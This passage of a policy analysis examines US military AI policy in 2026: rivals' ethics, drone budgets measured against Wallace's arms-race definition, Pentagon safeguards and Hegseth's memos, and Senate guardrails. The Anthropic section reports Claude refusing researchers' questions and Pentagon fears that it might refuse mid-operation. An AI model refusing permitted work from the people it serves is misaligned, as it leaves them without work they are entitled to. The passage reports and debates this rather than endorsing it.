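Officials who say that rivals face fewer moral limits may mean that those rivals have no ethics, that they have different ethics, or that nobody can hold them to account. The claim that a rival has no ethics is hard to defend in China's case. People inside its military and defence industry have written about civilian deaths and urged caution, and there is still no public evidence that the PLA is unusually keen to remove people from decisions. Russia's conduct in Ukraine makes the claim more believable for Russia, but mostly because of what it chooses to attack.

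The second version is probably true in some respects, such as privacy, but it is so vague that almost no evidence could disprove it. A government can put less weight on civilians' rights and more on keeping control of its weapons, so it could end up automating either more or less.

The third version is the best supported, and it holds for both countries. Neither has a court, legislature or press that could independently force the armed forces to keep a promise about human control. Chinese or Russian limits could therefore disappear quickly and without notice. Officials tend to suggest more dramatic consequences, but the lack of these checks doesn't mean that the limits have already disappeared, or that these governments will choose more autonomy than Washington does.

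American constraints are also changing. The United States still has public rules, military lawyers and critics who can sue or testify, but it opposes a binding treaty, and Hegseth's memo shows how quickly a new administration can change the country's attitude to risk. Kania noted that some Chinese military scholars criticise the ethics of American drone use, and that Beijing might cite American precedent to justify similar actions. If the United States loosens its rules because it believes its rivals have none, it weakens the evidence that it is more careful than they are.

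### Whether fewer scruples would help

A rival with fewer scruples might not fight better. Frank Kendall worried, though, that an enemy who cares less about civilians can act faster. Jamming is the clearest test, because a pilot who has lost the radio link can't approve anything.

Suppose two armies each send 100 drones, and each drone that attacks hits something (the numbers are invented). The pilots of 80 drones in each army choose a target before jamming cuts the link, and tracking software can finish the attack if necessary. Pilots choose correctly nine times in ten. The link to the other 20 drones fails before the pilot can choose a target. The careful army wastes those 20 drones, while the careless army lets them choose their own targets, which they do correctly half the time.

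| | Right targets | Wrong targets | Wasted drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful army | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| Careless army | 82 | 18 | 0 |

The careless army hits about 14% more of the right targets and more than twice as many of the wrong ones. This advantage is real but modest, and it depends on who is near the wrong targets. A commander without scruples loses nothing by hitting enemy civilians, but if the errors would hit his own troops, he might be better off wasting the drones. The Ukrainian expert quoted by UNN favours keeping operators partly because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone could threaten friendly forces. The advantage also shrinks if engineers can keep the radio link working for longer.

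A lack of scruples might instead help a country develop weapons faster, by letting it skip debates and reviews. The obstacles described by the Chinese writers Bresnick cites show little sign of this. They complained about scarce combat data, poor sensors, fragile communications and weak testing. A government can't solve any of these problems by caring less about ethics. Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* adds dependence on foreign chips and a possible shortage of skilled staff.

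Bresnick also suggests that the PLA's centralised decision-making could limit what it gains from decision support software. Advice that arrives in seconds isn't much use to an officer who has to wait hours for permission to act on it. The Party's freedom from outside scrutiny probably also harms the PLA, because if engineers fear that criticising a system will damage their careers, commanders may not learn about its faults until combat. People in American programmes hide bad news too, but more outsiders are looking for it.

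A country can also develop a weapon that it has scruples about using. Morgan and colleagues recommended that American autonomous weapons normally require a person to approve each use of lethal force, but that some be able to operate without that approval if the situation demands it, with controls that let commanders step in. A military that follows this advice can keep a strict rule in peacetime and relax it in a war. But it would have to test the less restricted setting beforehand to avoid discovering problems during a battle.

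## American spending, and whether the competition is an arms race

Two governments with similar scruples can still arm against each other as fast as they can afford to. Budgets are better evidence of whether they are doing so than speeches, because spending more on drones leaves less for ships, and announcing a race requires no such sacrifice. In April 2026, after a decade of talk about a race, the Pentagon asked Congress for sums large enough to match it, including a 240-fold increase for one drone office. Congress had still not agreed to that increase at the start of December.

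### What counts as an arms race

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race in a way that lets people check for one in budget figures. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he set three conditions:

- Two or more states increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time.
- They have "roughly comparable" capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
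- The increases come from the pressure of the rivalry, "not from domestic forces exogenous to this rivalry".

Wallace treated growth in military spending of 4 to 5% a year, after inflation, as normal. In an arms race, spending grows by more than 10% a year and sometimes by 20 or 25%. Spending doubles in about 16 years at 4.5% growth, about seven years at 10%, and about three years at 25%. The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a classic example of an arms race. A state that buys new weapons while its spending grows at an ordinary rate is only modernising, even if it has a particular enemy in mind.

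Paul Scharre applied this definition to AI in 2021. He agreed that the United States and China arguably had comparable capabilities and closely linked defence policies, but he thought the spending was far too small to count as an arms race. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. Private companies were investing much more, but mostly not in weapons.

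Scharre's figure is a share of the budget, whereas Wallace's threshold is a rate of growth. A programme with 0.7% of a budget could double in a year and add only 0.7% to the total. The small share therefore means that AI wasn't driving American defence spending in 2020, but AI spending could still have been growing quickly. To rerun the test fairly, we have to look at both the share and the growth rate. Scharre also notes that scholars often count rapid growth in military forces, as well as in spending, towards an arms race, which matters for weapons as cheap as drones.

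### From Replicator to a new command

In 2023 the Biden administration launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of "attritable" drones, cheap enough to lose, particularly for use in the Pacific. The Pentagon requested $500 million for it in fiscal 2025, according to Task & Purpose. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Trump administration set up in 2025, has since absorbed Replicator.

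The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* reports that the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The rise would apparently be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called the group a "pathfinder" that tests companies' systems and tells them what works.

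On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a larger organisation, the Autonomous Warfare Command. It will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities" to spread drones and robots through the armed forces, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Hegseth wants to establish it by 1 October 2027, which requires legislation, and a team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it. He also announced new career paths for troops who specialise in autonomous systems. The command and career paths are planned as permanent, although Hegseth has described the drone money as a one-time investment.

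### Why the 240-fold rise misleads

Combining existing budgets under one office makes that office's budget grow even if total spending doesn't, and something similar happened in the Pentagon's request. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings oversight of the department's drones together for the first time, and that $53.6 billion of it is for "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance. We should therefore compare the $53.6 billion with what the Pentagon previously wanted for all its drones.

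DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) gives the figures for that comparison. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon sought $16.5 billion, with $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone technology. For fiscal 2027 it sought the $53.6 billion plus another $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as collaborative combat aircraft (uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters).

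On those figures the total rises about 4.5 times, but the categories don't match well. Some of the $21 billion is for munitions. Military Times breaks down the $53.6 billion and finds that it already includes $14.4 billion for countering drones, as well as $13.5 billion for "contested logistics", which means supplying forces while an enemy tries to stop the supplies. The size of the increase depends on what we include:

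| What is compared | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group alone | $0.2259 billion received | $54.6 billion | about 240 times |
| All drone and counter-drone money, counted broadly | $16.5 billion sought | $74.6 billion | about 4.5 times |
| The $53.6 billion package only | $16.5 billion sought | $53.6 billion | about 3.2 times |
| The same package without logistics | $16.5 billion sought | $40.1 billion | about 2.4 times |

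The third row is probably the fairest comparison, though the Pentagon may have counted some logistics in its earlier figure too. Even the last row is an increase of about 140% in one year, so the request is abnormal, though far less so than the most striking figure suggests.

The Pentagon would also have up to five years to spend the $53.6 billion. Spread evenly, that would be less than $11 billion a year, below the $13.4 billion it sought for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. But the official said that the Pentagon would buy most heavily in the early years and could spend everything in two if necessary, and Congress might add more money later.

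A lot of this money isn't for AI, either. A drone that a soldier steers by hand still counts as an unmanned system. Only $4.5 billion of the $53.6 billion is labelled "collaborative autonomy", presumably software that lets drones work together, although some drones in the other categories will also use AI. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Pentagon separately requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which is more clearly AI spending. That is about 3% of the whole defence request, more than four times the share that Scharre found too small in 2021. He counted research, not infrastructure, so the two shares aren't strictly comparable. Still, if Congress provided the money, it would be much harder to argue that military AI is too small to matter in the budget.

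### What Congress had enacted by December 2026

Only $1 billion of the group's $54.6 billion was in the Pentagon's regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures with a simple majority, so the governing party may not need the opposition's votes. The Pentagon wanted $350 billion through reconciliation. Hurst's reasons were that reconciliation money is more flexible and suits both one-time increases and technology that changes quickly.

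In October 2026 Hegseth said he was seeking about $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems. This is almost certainly the same money as the $53.6 billion, although Military Times described the two as separate, which would bring the total to more than $100 billion. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026) quotes him saying that the $50 billion was "in the reconciliation bill" and would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, Project Agincourt and the new command. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) lists the $53.6 billion as part of the same $350 billion. The reconciliation bill is part of the $1.5 trillion defence request, and the two sums look separate only if the bill is mistaken for an addition to that request.

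The bill's prospects had been poor for months. Over the summer the House approved an outline for a reconciliation bill with $60 billion for defence, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. That was little more than the Pentagon wanted for drones alone. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which gave the Republicans until early January to pass it. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, said on 18 November that it was an "open question" whether his party had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question*. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reports that House Republicans said the bill had no chance unless the Senate paired it with spending cuts.

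The regular budget had also stalled, and none of the 12 annual spending bills had become law by 30 November (IBTimes UK, *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*). A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, largely at fiscal 2026 levels (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the committee that writes the spending bills, expected Congress to pass another stopgap lasting until February or March (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026).

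The draft bills give some idea of what Congress might accept. The House committee's version has $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate draft adds $3 billion for the group as part of $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. That $3 billion is about 6% of what the Pentagon wanted from reconciliation, but 13 times what the group received the year before.

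In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that if reconciliation fails, the department would give up some of its most expensive weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones, according to Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*. Drone spending could then grow very fast while total defence spending grew at an ordinary rate. Wallace's definition would class that as modernisation, because it counts total military spending.

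### The defence budget as a whole

American defence spending passes Wallace's 10% threshold on some measures and not on others. Bloomberg Government put the whole $1.5 trillion request 42% above the fiscal 2026 budget. This implies that the fiscal 2026 budget was about $1.06 trillion, probably including one-time money from an earlier reconciliation law. If Congress passed the $1.15 trillion regular request and nothing else, the total would be only about 9% higher. None of these figures allows for inflation:

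| What Congress passes, or what officials count | Growth on fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|
| The whole request | 42% |
| General defence funding, as officials described it to DefenseScoop | 22.6% |
| The regular request only, compared with everything in fiscal 2026 | about 9% |
| The autumn stopgap, if Congress keeps extending it | about zero |

The 22.6% figure probably compares the regular budgets and leaves out one-time money from both years. That is a reasonable method, and it puts the request above 10%. But replacing one-time money with regular money doesn't increase total spending, so the 9% figure is a better guide to how much more the Pentagon would have.

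Requests also come several steps before spending. Wallace wrote about outlays, the money a government pays out. Before a request becomes an outlay, Congress has to approve it and the Pentagon has to sign contracts, which can take a long time. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the Pentagon for having committed only half of the money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it. If the same happened again, a 42% budget increase would show up in outlays gradually over several years.

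One year of exceptional spending wouldn't by itself be an arms race. The Senate committee says the regular defence budget for fiscal 2027 would be the largest in American history after inflation, but that it follows years in which requests failed to keep up with prices. The committee also puts the draft budget at 3.22% of the American economy, well below the Cold War average. That share suggests the country isn't straining to keep up with anyone, but it doesn't rule out an arms race, because spending can grow fast and still be a small share of the economy.

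Counting weapons instead of dollars gives a different answer. The Army said in December 2025 that it would spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. A billion dollars is about 0.1% of the American defence budget, so an army could multiply its stock of drones many times without visibly changing total spending. Hegseth has spoken of buying millions in the coming years. Someone who defines an arms race by the growth of forces could reasonably say that the United States has started one in small drones, provided the drones are delivered and a rival is expanding its stock too.

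### What is known about China and Russia

An arms race needs abnormal growth in at least two countries, and the figures for America's rivals are much less reliable. China's official defence budget grew by a little over 7% a year from 2022 to 2025, which is above Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold. Outside analysts generally think China spends more on its military than it admits. The hidden spending affects the growth rate only if it is growing faster or slower than the published budget, which outsiders can't easily check.

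Russia's military spending grew by much more than 10% in some years after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The invasion is an obvious explanation for that growth, and it has little to do with American AI. Russia's economy is also far smaller than America's, so it is less clear that the two countries have the "roughly comparable" capabilities that Wallace required, at least outside nuclear weapons.

There are no reliable growth rates for spending on military AI alone. Frenkel and colleagues report that some researchers think China spends about as much as the United States on AI-backed weapons, but they also point out that budgets are secret and many programmes are still in research. Even if the researchers are right, equal spending in one year doesn't show how fast either country's spending is growing. China's drone budget is even harder to add up because part of it is a subsidy to private industry.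 Russia has also put money into drones and autonomy, but Frenkel and colleagues give no figure.

China could therefore be increasing its spending on military AI at an arms-race pace while its total budget grows by 7%, just as the United States could if Michael made his trade-offs. The public figures don't rule this out. But Hegseth's claim that America's adversaries were running a "wartime arms race" needs supporting evidence, and China's official budget doesn't provide it.

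### What is driving American spending

Even if American spending rises sharply, it fits Wallace's definition of an arms race only if the rivalry is the cause. The most direct evidence that it is comes from the American reaction to a parade in Beijing in September 2025. With Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un as his guests, Xi Jinping displayed drones that could fly into battle alongside fighter jets without a pilot. According to Frenkel and colleagues, three American defence and intelligence officials said the Pentagon concluded that its own programme was behind China's. The officials also thought Russia was ahead in building factories for advanced drones. American officials then pressed companies to work faster.

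In March 2026 the American company Anduril began making similar drones at a factory outside Columbus, Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One defence official described this as part of an effort to close the gap with China. It is a good example of a security dilemma, because a rival's display may have led officials to bring a weapon into production a few months sooner. But the parade probably wasn't the reason for the programme, since production was already scheduled and few companies could design a combat aircraft and build a factory for it in the six months after the parade. The money for such aircraft also appears to be in the $21 billion that Hurst listed separately, so the parade does little to explain the huge request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

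The Senate Appropriations Committee also cites China to justify its draft budget. It says the budget reflects the threat from "increasingly aligned adversaries", and names China first, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea. This is the committee's reasoning, not the Pentagon's. The committee also says that American operations in 2026 revealed shallow stocks of munitions, and that the armed forces have been slow to learn from modern battlefields. Replicator's focus on the Pacific is older evidence that American planners had China in mind when they began buying cheap drones in large numbers.

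When officials explained the drone request itself, however, they talked mostly about Ukraine. Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, told DefenseScoop that drones there fight other drones cheaply and on a large scale, and that the United States needed to "figure out how to take advantage of" this to protect its own forces. Like Ferguson, he pointed out that drones now change within weeks. Hegseth also cited "Ukraine's lesson" to justify the Autonomous Warfare Command, and he took that lesson to be the need for a system that adapts quickly.

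Iran provided a second lesson. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Task & Purpose that drones costing $100,000 were destroying radars worth millions. The American military's Southern Command, which covers Latin America, hopes to use the drone group's resources against what it calls "narcoterrorism". These uses for drones don't depend on a rivalry with China.

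Wallace's distinction between rivalry and domestic forces doesn't fit these wars very well. The war in Ukraine is neither a domestic force in American politics nor a response to Chinese spending. It showed every army at once that cheap drones work. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition among great powers by serving as testing grounds, and that battle-tested capabilities are already spreading. On that view, the war intensifies the rivalry because it shows what the weapons can do, and each government then worries about what its rival has learned.

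If China had no military AI, the United States would probably still have wanted many more drones, and better defences against them, after watching the war in Ukraine and fighting Iran. It would have had much less reason to prepare for thousands of drones over the Pacific, or perhaps to spend $46 billion on AI infrastructure. So China probably accounts for part of the size of the request, but we can't say how much.

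Much of the total's size comes from domestic politics. Hegseth told an Army conference in October that the goal, "come hell or high water", was to reach the president's figure of $1.5 trillion. He didn't derive that number from anything China spends. The timing was also political, since Republicans wanted to pass the money before they lost control of Congress. After months of war with Iran had used up missiles, Thune summed up the argument of his party's defence hawks as "we're running out of everything". Domestic politics then held the spending back, because some Republicans objected to adding to the national debt and many Democrats opposed the war.

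Some of the pressure for more spending comes from companies. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (2026), Adam Lackey of Onebrief, which sells AI-enabled military planning software, argued for a dedicated AI software budget and disclosed his company's commercial interest. His account also suggests that such companies have limited influence. He says the Pentagon pays for most such software from operating accounts that the Iran war has drained, and that a request for $87.6 billion in emergency funding included no dedicated money for it. He adds that the defence technology sector still receives less than 1% of what the Pentagon spends on contracts.

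Some executives have a more direct way to shape what the Pentagon wants. Vincent reports that Elon Musk and Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, will help direct Project Meridian, which is meant to identify the technologies that future wars will require. Both men run companies that could supply those technologies. The project began more than five months after the budget request, so it can't explain that request, but it could influence later ones.

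### How much of the definition is met

Wallace's conditions apply best to the United States and China:

| Condition | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Comparable capabilities and closely linked policies | Arguably met |
| Abnormal American growth | Requested but not enacted |
| Abnormal Chinese growth at the same time | Not met in the official budget; unknown for military AI |
| Rivalry as the cause | Partly met, alongside the wars in Ukraine and Iran and American politics |

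The competition isn't yet an arms race in Wallace's sense, but it is closer to one than it was in 2021. AI and drones are now a large enough part of the American budget request to affect the total, which was not true when Scharre wrote. If the next Congress approved most of the money and China's published budget began growing by more than 10% a year, the main remaining question would be what caused the spending increases.

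The case for accepting more risk doesn't depend on whether the competition is an arms race, because a country can fall dangerously behind a rival whose spending grows by 7% a year. But the figures weaken one argument for urgency. If Congress can argue over the money for most of a year, and the Pentagon can take another year to commit half of it, the few months needed for careful testing are unlikely to be the main source of delay.

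## What accepting more risk has meant in American policy

The Pentagon can rewrite most of its own rules without Congress, but it needs Congress's approval to multiply its drone budget. The argument for accepting more risk has therefore changed the rules faster than the budget. The size of that change depends on how strict the rules were before, and several of the old safeguards were weaker than people tend to assume.

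### The safeguards before 2026

The best-known American policy on military AI is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The United States was the first country to adopt such a detailed policy, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The directive bans no weapons, according to Lawfare, though many people, including some in the Pentagon, have thought it does. It sets out which systems are autonomous enough to need an extra review, and it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force without clearly defining them.

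An Army drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself would need one review before formal development and another before fielding, according to Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 policy revision as a Pentagon official (SOFREP). Laboratory work and field experiments need neither, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the process "in cases of urgent military need". The Pentagon may never have used the review in its first decade. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill to require review, or any that did had received a waiver.

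Garamone (2023) reported for the Pentagon in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the revision left the core of the policy unchanged. But it added the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" most directly addresses the problem of imperfect alignment. It means that people should be able to notice when a system behaves in ways they didn't intend, and switch it off.

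In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for putting such principles into practice, including continued monitoring of systems in use. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, told NPR that the tenets were important but not rules. She had directed a review, published in October 2026, for which GAO asked officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence of a problem. The division that teaches the rest of the Pentagon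 about these guidelines got permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had three in February 2026.

The Pentagon also has an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to judge whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In fiscal 2024 it received $10.6 million to oversee more of the programmes on a fast track that skips some of the usual steps. Two years later its oversight list included 15 of about 110 such programmes, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

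### What the January memo ordered

In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth ranked slowness as the bigger risk and made his 30-day deadline for putting newly released models into use "a primary procurement criterion". A company that delivers quickly therefore has an advantage over one that wants longer checks. Testing is still possible, but a three-month trial would end two months after the deadline.

Hegseth also included "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating "blockers". He seems to see testing itself as a blocker, since the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". But the sentence could also mean that officials should remove whatever delays testing, which many of his critics would welcome.

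A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can "waive non-statutory requirements", meaning those that Congress has not written into law. This power is broad, because the 2020 principles, the 2021 tenets and Directive 3000.09 are all Pentagon policy. Hegseth didn't mention the directive, which has its own waiver procedure, so it isn't clear that the board could set it aside. The undersecretary who runs the board also receives monthly reports on how fast the main AI projects are moving, so he may not be a neutral judge of what is slowing them down. Hegseth wants officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which gives the board a reason to grant waivers even when no war is near.

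Another provision keeps AI suppliers from prohibiting lawful uses of their products. Within 180 days, new contracts for AI services had to include "any lawful use" language, and Hegseth wanted models free of company policies that "may limit lawful military applications". He also told the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. He did not repeal or mention the 2020 principles, so officials must work out how far they still apply.

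Some of the new rules require officials to justify refusing a request. Under the memo, an official who refuses the AI office's request for data must explain why within seven days. A second Hegseth memo applies the same idea to fielding defences against drones, where previously only the person who wanted to field a system had to make the case. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that since 28 September 2026 anyone who rejects a request for such a system has had to sign an explanation, and that commanders should weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the system. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days.

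The second memo is easier to defend. It covers equipment that mostly attacks machines, doesn't change the rules on when troops may use that equipment, and allows interim approval only when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The January memo has no comparable condition for frontier models.

### What still binds the Pentagon

The board cannot waive laws, so acts of Congress, the Constitution and the law of war still apply. Not every internal rule has become looser, either. New software instructions, in force since 8 September, treat code written by AI as "unverified input" and require a person to approve AI-generated changes to anything critical to safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

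The status of Directive 3000.09 is less certain. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. Earlier versions could each stand for up to ten years. The deadline passed in early September, but as of the start of December there appears to be no public report of a new text. Unless the Pentagon has issued one quietly, the 2023 version still applies.

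An update could loosen or tighten the directive. The law firm Crowell (2026) thought the order might signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what he was considering, because he fears that taking people out of the decision to kill will make it easier to go to war. Horowitz was less worried, and said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusted the military to put reliability first. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software linking sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring some decision support under the directive's rules.

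A defense official assured NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive calls only for appropriate human judgment, which a commander could arguably exercise by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then chooses its own target. If the Pentagon wants a person to approve every attack, it could easily say so in the update.

### The dispute with Anthropic

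Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, accepted military work in general. It had loosened its terms for national security customers, and Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. But Anthropic's contracts still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Both prohibitions conflicted with the "any lawful use" clause.

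Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the clause. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude was "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

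Amodei's public reasons were that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance at home was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon was also concerned about reliability, fearing that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon based this fear on two earlier episodes. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had once complained that an operation under consideration would break its terms. Anthropic later fixed the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment.

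The Pentagon had told its staff to accept imperfect alignment, yet it excluded one of the leading models partly because the model might not do as commanders wished. It seems more willing to accept an AI that makes mistakes than one that refuses orders. This preference is defensible, since a commander can plan around a known error rate but not around a refusal that depends on a supplier's policy. But if Amodei was right about reliability, giving the model full control of a weapon could also lead to deaths.

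Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws:

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for speaking out | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
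| Effect | A permanent injunction against the first designation | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts |

The Washington court ruled against Anthropic without finding that the company meant any harm. It held that the second law requires no hostile motive, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, and it excused the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure beforehand as harmless. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malice. The two rulings don't strictly contradict each other, but they leave Anthropic in a bad position. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone who relies on the company's models.

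On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided on the request by the start of December.

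Competition with China gave the government a reason to keep Claude as well as a reason to demand fewer limits on it. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 17 former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations warned that the ruling could cut the government off from advanced AI while it competes with China. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber abilities. Another former official compared stopping Mythos to "unilateral disarmament". The government also acted inconsistently. A July order to contractors did not last, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, kept using Anthropic's technology.

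The former officials also argued that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a ban. Other companies besides Anthropic face that danger. According to Crowell, Trump's June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Trump also wrote that the use of AI must respect Americans' civil liberties. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, dismissed this as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

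### Guardrails in Congress

Congress could make some of these safeguards binding. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorization bill, which sets military policy for the year. The committee's Republican majority accepted a set of AI rules that mostly came from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main ones:

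- Operators must be able to supervise autonomous systems, intervene and switch to manual control.
- Systems must keep records of the data and logic they use to select targets.
- The Pentagon must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI may not make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.
- The review process in Directive 3000.09 becomes law.

The last rule would affect the January memo most, because the Barrier Removal Board could not waive a review that Congress had required. The bill would also put the operational test office, which may lose two-thirds of its budget, in charge of the large job of checking that these systems work against an enemy who adapts.

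The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, much as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had combined urgency with testing. According to NOTUS, the bill doesn't describe what appropriate human judgment would look like in practice. It also omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, and its protections for Americans against surveillance are less specific than those in some of the other Democratic bills. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that new technology can make any such policy out of date within six months.

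The bill then stalled for reasons that had little to do with AI. On 14 July senators voted 50 to 46 for a motion to move towards debating it, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*, but the motion failed because ending a debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that Democrats were blocking the bill in protest at the war with Iran. This also delayed the guardrails, most of which Democrats had written.

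The House passed its own version in July, and in November the two chambers were still negotiating a final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. None of the Senate's AI rules had become law by the start of December. If the final bill omits them, their supporters will have a better chance in the new Congress. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee when Democrats take control on 3 January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

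### Whether America is still the more constrained side

The claim that the United States is more constrained than China or Russia can become less true if American constraints loosen, even if nothing changes in Beijing or Moscow. That claim rested partly on the Pentagon's own rules. As far as outsiders can tell, Directive 3000.09 is still in force, but it is weaker evidence of restraint than it was in 2023, because the president has ordered Hegseth to rewrite it and the department can waive its own requirements.

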